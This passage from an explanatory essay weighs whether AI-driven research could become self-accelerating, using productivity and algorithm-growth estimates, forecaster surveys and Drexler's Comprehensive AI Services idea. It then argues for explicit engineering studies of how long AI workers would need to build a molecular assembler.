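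Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. However, they also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when every stage of training counts, instead of threefold. That would raise R to about 2.1. The result changes a lot with these two numbers:

| Staff productivity gain over 16 points | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve tenfold a year |
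|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Three of the four combinations fall short of 1, which supports the finding that the feedback is not yet strong enough, but the fourth exceeds 1, so the finding is far from secure. The 9 per cent is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each index point to be rising. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain from their newest model in late 2026. If they were right, the rise from fourfold would meet the 15 per cent threshold, provided it came from seven index points or fewer. But METR considered those polls very weak evidence, and research effort depends on computing for experiments as well as on people's productivity. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing for experiments and other work outside its final training runs.

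In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's contributors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a similar model, with a threshold like the one above which an epidemic spreads. In that model, AI development could cross the threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration, and it could also be very fast without crossing it.

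Forecasters were cautious about how soon progress would speed up. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing, which counts both more chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave it an 8 per cent chance.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not speed up engineering. Cunningham and colleagues think work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, is more likely to accelerate than work in messier fields. Assembler design would remain one of those messier fields until chemists had a simulator they could trust.

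### Drexler's later view

In 1986 Drexler saw AI mainly as a way to get assemblers sooner. According to *Eric Drexler* on the EA Forum, his more recent research has focused on the risks of AI, and he developed an approach to them called Comprehensive AI Services. He set it out in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, which has the same title as his London talk.

Drexler argues there that companies can get the benefits of superintelligence without building one all-purpose mind. They can build many systems that each do a limited job, including the job of developing new systems. Automation would then speed up AI research step by step, while people kept choosing the goals. This resembles his automated engineer of 1986. The main difference is that the feedback loop no longer depends on molecular machines, and atomically precise manufacturing is only one of many technologies people might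 use AI to develop.

He was partly right about how companies would use AI. The agents that ported Bun had separate jobs, but they were all copies of a general-purpose model, which is closer to the all-purpose mind he thought unnecessary.

### The missing engineering studies

Epoch AI's essay quotes Ajeya Cotra, who studies the future of AI, as expecting molecular nanotechnology or similarly advanced inventions within a year or two of AI taking over research. Epoch AI's researchers think AI could plausibly improve very quickly once it could do all AI research. But they object that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become and have thought very little about how difficult the inventions are.

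The estimates of nanotechnology's difficulty in earlier sections are little more than guesses, but they show what Cotra's forecast requires. Titotal guessed that nanotechnology would take at least 60 more years at the current pace, and Hanson guessed one to three centuries. At ten years of progress per calendar year, it would take at least 6 years by titotal's guess and 10 to 30 by Hanson's. To arrive in one or two years, it would have to advance at least 30 times as fast as now by titotal's guess, and 50 to 300 times as fast by Hanson's. These calculations assume that nanotechnology research would speed up as much as technology on average, which nobody has shown.

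To improve such forecasts, Epoch AI proposes that researchers define one technology exactly, state their assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are and how fast they think, and then estimate how long those workers would need to develop it. Researchers would not have to predict what a superintelligence might think of, because if a billion AI workers at the level of top human experts could build an assembler in a few years, smarter ones could too.

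Studies of this kind have sometimes worked without AI. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space, 41 years before a rocket got there. Epoch AI admits that it chose examples that had succeeded. Tsiolkovsky also showed only that space travel was possible, and could not have used his equation to predict how long it would take.

Epoch AI could name only one public study with explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's work on solar power. Solar power is an easier subject than an assembler because people already make solar panels and know how much energy and material they need. Phoenix estimated the time to get from one fabricator to a full nanofactory, but a study of the first assembler would also have to estimate how many successive prototypes are needed and how long each would take to build and test.
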